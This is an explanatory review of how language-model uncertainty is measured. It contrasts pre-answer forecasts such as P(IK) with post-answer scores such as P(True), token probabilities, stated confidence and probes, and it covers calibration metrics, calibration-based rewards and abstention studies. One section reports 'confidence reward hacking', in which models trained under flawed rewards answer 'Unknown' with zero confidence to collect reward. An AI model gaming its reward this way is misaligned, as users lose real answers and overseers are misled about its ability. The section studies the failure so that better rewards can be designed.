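# How language models' uncertainty about their own answers is measured, and how this differs from predicting success before answering

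## What is being estimated before and after an answer

In the study of large language models, uncertainty quantification means estimating how likely a model is to answer a question correctly when the correct answer isn't available. The estimate can be made before or after the model answers. An estimate made afterward is about the particular answer the model gave. For example, if a model is asked who the third president of the United States was and writes "James Monroe", a low estimate would warn the reader that the answer may be wrong. An estimate made beforehand is based on the question alone and forecasts whether whatever the model writes will be correct. If this forecast is low, the question can be sent to a stronger model or a person instead, so the first model doesn't have to produce an answer. The two estimates are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1 that researchers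 later check against whether the answer was right.

### From question to graded answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a question gets the same answer every time. Sampling picks tokens at random, so the answer can vary between runs. At temperature 1, each token's chance of being picked equals the probability the model computed for it; other temperatures make these chances more or less even.

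The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. This is the chance that the model writes exactly that string, not the chance that the answer is right. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer written as two strings, so the model's probability is split between them. Each additional token also multiplies the product by another number below one, so long answers get low probabilities whether or not they are true.

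A language model processes text by passing a long vector of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and a last step turns the final version into next-token probabilities. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether the answer will be correct. At the last token of the question, a probe can only forecast whether the model will succeed, while at the last token of the answer it can assess a particular answer. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) make an estimate at the earlier point without training anything. They prompt the model to reply yes or no to whether it can answer the question accurately, then compute the probability of "Yes" from the hidden state at that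 point, before the model has generated any tokens.

Researchers then have to decide whether the answer was right, which is trivial for multiple-choice questions. For free text, they use a correctness function, a rule that compares the answer with a reference answer. It may count shared words, measure the similarity of embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), or use another language model as a judge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, using seven correctness functions. Changing only the correctness function changed how the methods ranked. Answer length was part of the cause. Some word-overlap measures give short answers higher marks, and some uncertainty scores rate short answers as more certain, so the two can correlate regardless of whether the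 answers are right. A baseline that measured only answer length was competitive under word-overlap and embedding grading but came last under model judges, whose grades were closest to those of human annotators. Grading errors unrelated to the uncertainty score do less harm, because they move every method's results towards chance without favouring any method.

A figure for how well a method detects errors always depends on which grader judged the answers, and Liang and colleagues complain that papers often leave the grader implicit. Even so, 146 of the 159 papers in their survey measure against correctness.

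### Two probabilities and some vocabulary

The post-answer estimate is of P(correct | question, answer), the probability that a particular answer is right. The pre-answer estimate is of P(correct | question). *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) defines both for reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of working before they answer, and its post-answer probability also takes that working into account. It defines the pre-answer probability over all the responses the model might sample. If a model samples 30 answers to one question and 20 are right, the pre-answer target is two thirds for every answer, while the post-answer target is 1 for each of the 20 right answers and 0 for each of the 10 wrong ones. A predictor that gives 0.67 for all 30 therefore matches the pre-answer target but can't help decide which answers to discard.

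Chen and colleagues define the forecast by the greedy answer instead of by sampling, and count a question as within the model's knowledge if that answer is correct. Each question then has a target of 1 or 0. Because greedy decoding involves no random sampling, a forecast of 0.67 can only express the forecaster's uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. The question also determines the answer, so a predictor with access to the model and unlimited computing power would gain nothing by waiting for it. Waiting gives other predictors the result of a computation they have not done themselves.

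Intrinsic uncertainty quantification estimates how reliable a generated answer is from the model's own outputs, probabilities or hidden states, without a reference answer or an outside checker. It covers token probabilities, the model's assessment of its own answer, agreement among several sampled answers, and probes, which need graded answers for training but not for use. It excludes looking the answer up or using a second model as a judge. An estimate from the hidden state at the end of the question also relies on the model's internals, but it is a pre-answer estimate because the model has not yet generated an answer. The term is sometimes used more loosely. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) measures intrinsic uncertainty by how consistent a model's answers are across samples, though its framework also allows measures based on internal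 representations.

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, which many writers treat as opposites on one scale. Uncertainty, written U(x), is the spread of the model's possible answers and depends only on the question x. Confidence, written C(x, s), depends on both the question and a particular answer s. Suppose a model answers the presidents question ten times, giving Jefferson seven times and Monroe three. The question has a single uncertainty, but each answer has its own confidence: 0.7 for Jefferson and 0.3 for Monroe, if we use the share of samples as the measure. Someone given the answer Monroe would need the 0.3. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues found that confidence was a more reliable guide than uncertainty to whether a given response was correct.

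A confidence of 0.7 can also be checked against how often answers given that confidence are correct, whereas spread has no correct value to compare it with. For example, as of 2023, the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl in February 2018, in the 2017 season, so a model that sometimes answers 2017 and sometimes 2018 has spread-out answers but no wrong ones. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the distinction between spread and confidence to only part of the field, so readers have to check which quantity each paper is referring to.

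Computing U(x) usually requires sampling answers first to measure their spread, so it is not usually a pre-answer estimate, even though it depends on the question alone. Chen and colleagues, however, use the same symbol for a quantity they compute before any answer exists.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a model faces 100 questions so alike that nothing in their wording tells the easy ones from the hard ones, and it gets 60 right. The best forecast is then 0.6 for every question. Now suppose some post-answer method looks at each answer and gives one of two scores:

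| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 40 | 6 | 34 |

*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. Of the 60 answers scored 0.9, 54 (90%) are right, and of the 40 scored 0.15, 6 (15%) are right, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. The constant forecast of 0.6 is also perfectly calibrated, because 60% of all the answers are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across groups of cases with similar scores, weighted by group size. Both sets of scores have an ECE of zero here. Finlay and colleagues caution against relying on ECE alone because a model that states its average accuracy every time can appear well calibrated while giving no information about which answers are wrong.

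That missing quality is *discrimination*, how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 54 × 34 = 1,836 of them and ties in 528, so the AUROC is (1,836 + 528/2) / 2,400 = 0.875. The constant forecast ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

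Conversely, AUROC does not measure calibration. Changing 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.15 to 0.60 preserves the ranking, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But the ECE is now 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.234, and anyone who believed the 0.60 would accept answers that are wrong 85% of the time.

Either fault raises the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. The constant forecast is off by 0.4 on the 60 right answers and by 0.6 on the 40 wrong ones, so its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The post-answer scores have a Brier score of 0.105, and their overconfident version has one of about 0.191.

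The post-answer scores average (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.6, the same as the forecast, but they vary around that average. Their variance is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.054 + 0.081 = 0.135, which is exactly how much the Brier score falls, from 0.24 to 0.105. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) sets out a standard decomposition in which the Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, minus the variance of the success rates associated with the different scores, plus a penalty for miscalibration. When the scores are calibrated, the penalty is zero and the success rates equal the scores, so the Brier score is 0.24 − 0.135 = 0.105.

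The example favours post-answer scores because it assumes that the questions all look alike. Suppose instead that they come in two recognisable kinds, fifty that the model gets right nine times in ten and fifty that it gets right three times in ten. A forecaster can now give 0.9 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second, which lowers the forecast's Brier score to 0.15. If the post-answer Brier score stays at 0.105, the advantage of waiting for the answer shrinks by two thirds. When both the forecasts and the post-answer scores are calibrated, this advantage equals the variance of the post-answer scores minus the variance of the forecasts. It is never negative for the best possible estimates, because a post-answer estimate can use the question as well as the answer. Actual methods fall short of the best possible estimates and can fail to use the information in the answer.

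Brier scores are hard to compare between models because they depend on each model's accuracy. As Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) point out in *PredictaBoard*, a constant forecast at a model's average accuracy q scores q(1 − q). For a model that is right 90% of the time, this is 0.09, which is better than the scores of the informative forecasts in the table above, even though a constant forecast can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

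The accuracy-rejection curve is perhaps the most practical of these tools for deciding which answers to use. It plots accuracy on the accepted cases against the share of cases rejected, starting with the lowest scores. Accuracy is 0.6 when nothing is rejected. Rejecting the 40 answers with score 0.15 leaves 60 answers, of which 54 are right, so accuracy rises to 0.9. The constant forecast gives no reason to reject one case before another, so its curve stays flat, on average, at 0.6. Pacchiardi and colleagues also set a tolerable error rate and use the curve to find how many cases can be accepted. At a tolerance of 10%, 60 of the 100 answers can be accepted using the post-answer scores.

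### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study at the AI company Anthropic, introduced two names still used for these estimates. It tested four base models, trained only to predict text, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These models are small and old by present standards, and the numbers below are historical.

The study started with multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters closely matched how often those answers were right. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. The researchers then tried a simpler format, in which the model judges whether one proposed answer is true or false, and this became the post-answer method.

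The model first answers a question, with sampling at temperature 1. A new prompt then repeats the question, gives the sampled text as "Proposed Answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). The method requires no training, and nothing explicitly identifies the proposed answer as the model's own. In a variant, the model samples five answers, and the prompt lists all five as "brainstormed ideas" and asks the true-or-false question about one of them.

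The tasks were trivia (TriviaQA), filling in a missing word in a passage (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school mathematics word problems (GSM8k) and short programs (HumanEval). Without examples from the task in the prompt, P(True) already separated right answers from wrong ones, but its values were badly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. Adding twenty examples made the calibration fairly good but improved the AUROC much less. The brainstormed answers helped more on tasks with short answers than on programs and word problems. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers in general, and this gap widened with model size. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" interprets this as a sign that checking improves faster than generating. However, models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than their own. A model's own answers may be harder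 to judge because they lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether the variation among a model's answers predicts correctness. They sampled 200 answers per question and computed their entropy, which is low when the model keeps giving the same answer. Low entropy was associated with correct answers on trivia questions. On HumanEval's programming problems, entropy became a worse predictor as models got larger, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

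P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is estimated before the model answers, and unlike P(True) it needs training. For each question, the model samples 30 answers at temperature 1, and the researchers grade them, using string comparison for TriviaQA. Each graded answer becomes a training item that pairs the question with a label, IK if the answer was right and IDK if it was wrong. A question with 20 right answers therefore appears 20 times as IK and 10 times as IDK, so the training target is about two thirds. The researchers add a "value head", a small extra output that gives a single probability, and train it together with the whole model, computing the loss only at the final token of the question. At test time they read the head at that same token, before the model has generated an answer. They had also tried asking the model to state a percentage in words, but dropped this after seeing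 no large gain in early experiments.

The table gives two measures for the 52-billion-parameter model. For each measure, the first value is from training on trivia alone and the second is from training on every task except GSM8k.

| Test task | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: broad training | Brier: trivia only | Brier: broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
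| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On trivia, P(IK) was well calibrated and ranked questions well. On tasks it had not trained on, its ranking partly carried over, but its calibration mostly did not. For example, a head trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but had a Brier score of 0.194, which training on arithmetic cut to 0.042. On LAMBADA the Brier score was 0.431, well above the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, because the head gave uniformly low values to questions the model could often answer. The head was generally underconfident on new tasks. On GSM8k, which neither training set included, broader training improved calibration but shifted the errors to overconfidence.

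The forecasts responded sensibly to information in the prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although training had used only questions without added context. Hints to GSM8k problems raised P(IK), and hints that revealed more of the solution raised it more. Misleading hints raised it less than good ones, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

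The head may have learned only how hard a question is in general, and nothing specific to its own model, a concern discussed in a footnote in the paper. To test this, the researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design, A and B, with different pretraining data, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. On the 650 that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's average was therefore about 0.06 higher on the questions it got right. The researchers then trained each model to forecast the other's results. For forecasting B's results, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 when starting from A. For forecasting A's results, the AUROC was 0.863 from either starting point. Some of what P(IK) measures is specific to the model,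 but most of it seems to reflect difficulty that both models share.

Success rate is an imperfect measure of knowledge. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" credits the researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picked integers from that range at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) target would be about 0.75.

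These experiments cannot show which of the two estimates is better, because they were obtained and scored differently. P(True) was obtained by prompting alone and P(IK) by retraining the whole model. The AUROC of P(True) measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, while the AUROC of P(IK) in the table measures how well it separates questions the model gets right more than half the time from the rest. A fair comparison has to obtain both estimates from the same model in the same way, as later experiments did. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the confidence that models state after answering is usually better than their confidence before answering, generally by a modest margin.

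## The case for judging the answer that was given

A person who gets an answer from a language model wants to know whether to rely on it, and a forecast made beforehand can't distinguish a right answer to the question from a wrong one. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) want models to state their confidence first because this saves computation, but they acknowledge that forecasting success is a fundamentally harder question than judging a specific answer.

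An answer also makes new checks possible. Someone asked for the prime factors of 8,633 may not know whether they will find them, but anyone shown "89 and 97" can multiply the two to check. Most answers are harder to check, but a proposed date or name can still conflict with other things the model has learned, which the question alone wouldn't reveal.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest score for an answer is its own probability, which the model computes anyway while writing. For a question x and an answer made of tokens a₁ to a_L, this is

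P(answer | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(a_L | x, a₁, …, a_L₋₁)

Length normalisation takes the L-th root of the product, where L is the number of tokens in the answer. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities and corrects for the product's bias against long answers. The three tokens in the earlier example, whose product was 0.684, have a geometric mean of 0.88. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each have a product of only 0.36 but a geometric mean of 0.95, so normalising reverses the ranking of the two answers.

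Correcting for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a twenty-token sentence gives the year of a battle, and the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the year and 0.99 to each of the other nineteen tokens. The geometric mean is 0.93.

Length normalisation also doesn't solve the problem that the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics. It writes "London" with probability 0.40, "London, England" with 0.25, "It was London" with 0.20 and "Paris" with 0.15. The model answers London with a total probability of 0.85, but the most probable string gets only 0.40. On another question, the model writes "Oslo" half the time and "Bergen" half the time, so each string gets 0.5. String probability therefore ranks either of those answers above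 London, even though the model answers London 85% of the time. Length normalisation can't recover the missing 0.45 because it works on one string at a time. Recovering it requires drawing several samples and grouping them by meaning.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty because each option has a single letter. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescales them to sum to one, and uses the largest as the confidence. For open-ended answers, it still uses the length-normalised probability.

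By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, it has usually already reached that answer in its working, so the answer's tokens are highly probable whether or not the working was sound. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this inflation on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probabilities of the answer tokens were far too high, with a very poor ECE of 0.36, but they still ranked the answers usefully, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method compared on that dataset.

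### Asking the model about its answer

Self-evaluation gives the model its own answer to judge. P(True), described above, is the probability the model assigns to the word "true" or to the letter labeling that option. Stated confidence requires only the model's written output, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

Researchers ask models for their confidence in many ways. A widely used 2023 prompt by Tian and colleagues asks the model for its best guess and, in the same reply, the probability, between 0 and 1, that the guess is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 in a separate request after the answer, and explains what 0, 70 and 100 mean. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses both arrangements with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek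 Flash. One call returns a short answer with a confidence, and a second call estimates P(True) for that fixed answer.

The confidence that models state is usually too high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. The rest clustered on a few high values, even when the answers were wrong.

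Confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask for. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) drew on a psychological theory that people appraise a situation along several dimensions. They had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate seven things from 1 to 10: confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals. They treated low effort as a prediction of success.

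Effort and ability predicted errors best for most models, and the ratings related to emotion added little. The best single rating beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, depending on task difficulty and whether the model was proprietary. This somewhat overstates the alternatives' advantage, since the best of seven ratings, picked after the results are in, can't do worse than confidence. The result for effort is more reliable because it recurs across models and measures. When the researchers converted the ratings to rough probabilities, effort had the lowest calibration error and best separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging all seven ratings did worse than confidence alone, but a combination learned from graded answers did better.

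Effort ratings were most useful on tasks that need reasoning. On tasks that mainly need recall, ratings of confidence and ability were more often the best predictors, which makes sense because remembering a fact takes little work whether the memory is right or wrong. A rating of effort is arguably more about the question than the answer, so its success only partly supports the view that reliability has to be judged from the answer. However, the rating kept most of its predictive value when Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for outside ratings of task difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, so the rating depends on the model as well as the task.

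### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns no more than a confident mistake. Damani and colleagues proposed a replacement called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence s between 0 and 1, and then receives

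R = 1[correct] − (s − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the Brier score of that one answer.

Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The model receives 1 − (1 − s)² if it is right and −s² if it is wrong, so the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − s)²] − (1 − p)s² = 2ps − s² = p² − (s − p)²

The term (s − p)² is zero only when s equals p, so a model does best by reporting the true probability. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40 and stating 0.5 earns 0.45. A model that does this earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

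Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and then also tested it on six other datasets.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets AUROC | Other datasets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
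| Ordinary reward, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR lost almost no accuracy and nearly removed the calibration error on the kind of question it was trained on. On the other datasets its ECE was 0.21, which is still large but less than half that of ordinary training. The separate classifier was a second model of the same size, trained to read each problem and its solution. RLCR did slightly better than this classifier on HotpotQA and was clearly better at ranking answers on the other datasets.

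Some of these gains may not come from inspecting the answer. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so a model could learn to lower its confidence whenever evidence is missing, which it could detect before answering.

Without the first term of the reward, an honest model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero both when p is 1 and when p is 0. The first term is therefore essential, because without it a model can get the maximum reward by writing an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and worked out which rewards prevent it. Such a reward must favour stating the true probability, and an honest model's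 expected reward must never fall as its answer becomes more likely to be right.

Doubling the Brier term in RLCR breaks this condition. The honest model's expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives zero. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65.

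Tan and colleagues then trained models on these rewards to see whether the hacking occurred in practice. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on their version of HotpotQA with some sources removed.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| 1 − (1 − s)² (RLCR) | −s² | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| 1 − 2(1 − s)² | −2s² | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
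| 1 + ln(s) | ln(1 − s) | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| −(1 − s)² | −s² | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost 16% of its accuracy on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This fits the algebra, because hard questions are the ones where p falls below one half. Some models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did no visible harm on one set of mathematics problems (BigMath) but reduced accuracy to almost nothing on another (DeepMath-103K).

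Meeting the condition did not guarantee good accuracy either. With one reward that meets it, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, accuracy on easy DeepMath-103K problems was only 0.33, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary reward.

Rewards that share the same optimum can still lead a model to err in different directions. Some penalise overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards by this bias and found that the trained models mostly followed the ranking. Models trained only for correctness were the most overconfident. On BigMath, the RLCR reward gave well-calibrated confidence.

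Wang and colleagues identify a limit that remains wherever the reward's optimum is set. A model learns only from the confidence values it states during training, and the update to each value is proportional to how often the model already states it. A model that states 0.95 almost every time therefore gets little training signal about 0.4, even when 0.4 would have earned a higher reward. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted among a few high values until its average confidence was about right, but it had not become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the mathematics benchmark MinervaMath than on Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

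This conflicts with Damani and colleagues' finding that AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.69. They used a different model and task, and missing paragraphs may be an easier cue to learn from than a flaw in a proof.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. Using the success rate alone would give every answer to a question the same target, so the model would not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also train the model on equal numbers of examples at each target value, so that it learns to state low confidence. Across 16 benchmarks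 and five reinforcement learning methods, this training improved both calibration and discrimination.

### Probes at the answer tokens

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities are both computed from its hidden states, and some information may be lost in the process. A probe reads the hidden states directly. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network that could tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of a model processing them. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues found that such probes generalised to datasets they were not trained on little better than a baseline that used the model's output scores.

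A hidden-state probe that does well alone may only be detecting information already available from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested this by building the strongest output-based predictor they could and measuring what hidden states added to it. Their baseline combined five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals that included token probabilities and agreement among samples. They fitted a classifier to each kind, combined their scores, and then added a hidden-state probe's score as a sixth input.

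Both tasks came from cybersecurity. In the recall task, a model read the description of an attack technique or software weakness and wrote its catalogue identifier. A response counted as an error only if it contained an invented identifier, so a real but wrong identifier passed. The probe's input was the average hidden state over the identifier's tokens. In the other task, which was multiple choice, the input was the hidden state at the answer letter.

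| Model and task | Output-based AUROC | Hidden-state AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On the recall task, the probe scores well alone but adds almost nothing to an output-based predictor. The task is easy for that predictor because the same identifiers can appear in both training and test data, and for Qwen the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. On multiple-choice questions, the probe alone outperformed everything in the output-based predictor, and adding it raised the AUROC by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama. Part of Llama's gain arose because the output-based predictor used only the text of the chosen option, although Llama tends to write an explanation too. When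 Li, Ma and Wang included the full response, the gain fell to 0.04.

So hidden states hold some information about errors that is hard to get from the output, but much less than a probe's AUROC alone suggests. The comparison is also slightly unfair to probes, because the output-based predictor needs repeated samples of the answer and a probe needs only one pass. But needing less computation matters less if the probe fails on new material. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, a linear probe trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of only 0.53 on other datasets.

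### Whether models act on their confidence

Researchers measure all these scores, and a model could carry a signal of its own reliability without using it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer or abstain.

Researchers wrote four answer options for each of 1,000 hard factual questions. In the first phase, a model had to choose one. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave its chosen option, corrected for overconfidence using a separate set of 1,000 questions. In a separate request, they showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second phase, the model saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

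OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. Given the choice, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence when it had to answer predicted where it would abstain. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. With all predictors on a common scale, confidence had an effect of 0.99, about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, of how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, or of any feature of the question's wording.

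Confidence was a strong predictor of abstaining only in comparison with the other predictors. Alone, it gave a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (0 means no predictive value), so most of the variation in abstaining remained unexplained. GPT-4o also did not choose very well when to abstain. The confidence score had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions, so discarding the least confident 57% of answers would normally leave far fewer errors than GPT-4o made.

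A correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, so in the third phase the researchers intervened on the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. On 25 of them it clearly preferred its answer to abstaining, and on the other 25 it had only a slight preference for its answer. The difference between the two groups' average hidden states gave the researchers a direction. They then added a small multiple of this direction to the hidden states, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions.

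Without intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered differed much less between these two extremes, at 59.2% and 53.7%. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

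This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining. The direction may therefore partly encode a tendency to pick the abstention option, in which case we would expect it to affect abstention. The 67% estimate has the same weakness, because the measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of the abstention option.

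In the fourth phase, the researchers instead varied the rule, telling the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold set between 0% and 100%. For GPT-4o, this threshold and the confidence measured in the first phase had almost equal effects on abstention, 1.03 and 1.09 on the common scale. The model was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

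In all four models tested, the phrases the models used to describe their confidence also predicted abstention, even after the researchers accounted for the option probabilities. This was true although the phrases were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence seems to reflect something that affects the model's behaviour but is only loosely tied to whether the answer is right.

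Models vary greatly in how much they act on such signals. In the second phase, abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models, and the researchers left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found similar differences when they asked models to reflect before deciding whether to answer. They scored abstention by F1, which is high only if a model skips most of the questions it would get wrong and few of those it would get right. Reflecting on effort raised the F1 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 0.32 to 0.59, but that of Gemini 3.0 Flash only from 0.04 to 0.07, because Gemini almost always answered anyway.

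### How much the score depends on the prompt

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the same answer often gets a noticeably different score when the question is asked differently. If reliability belongs to a particular answer, the score should stay roughly the same. Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, giving 20 combinations. Each model gave an answer and a confidence in reply to the 2023 prompt described above. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed, and computed the answer's length-normalised probability after different prompts.

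| Score for the same answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

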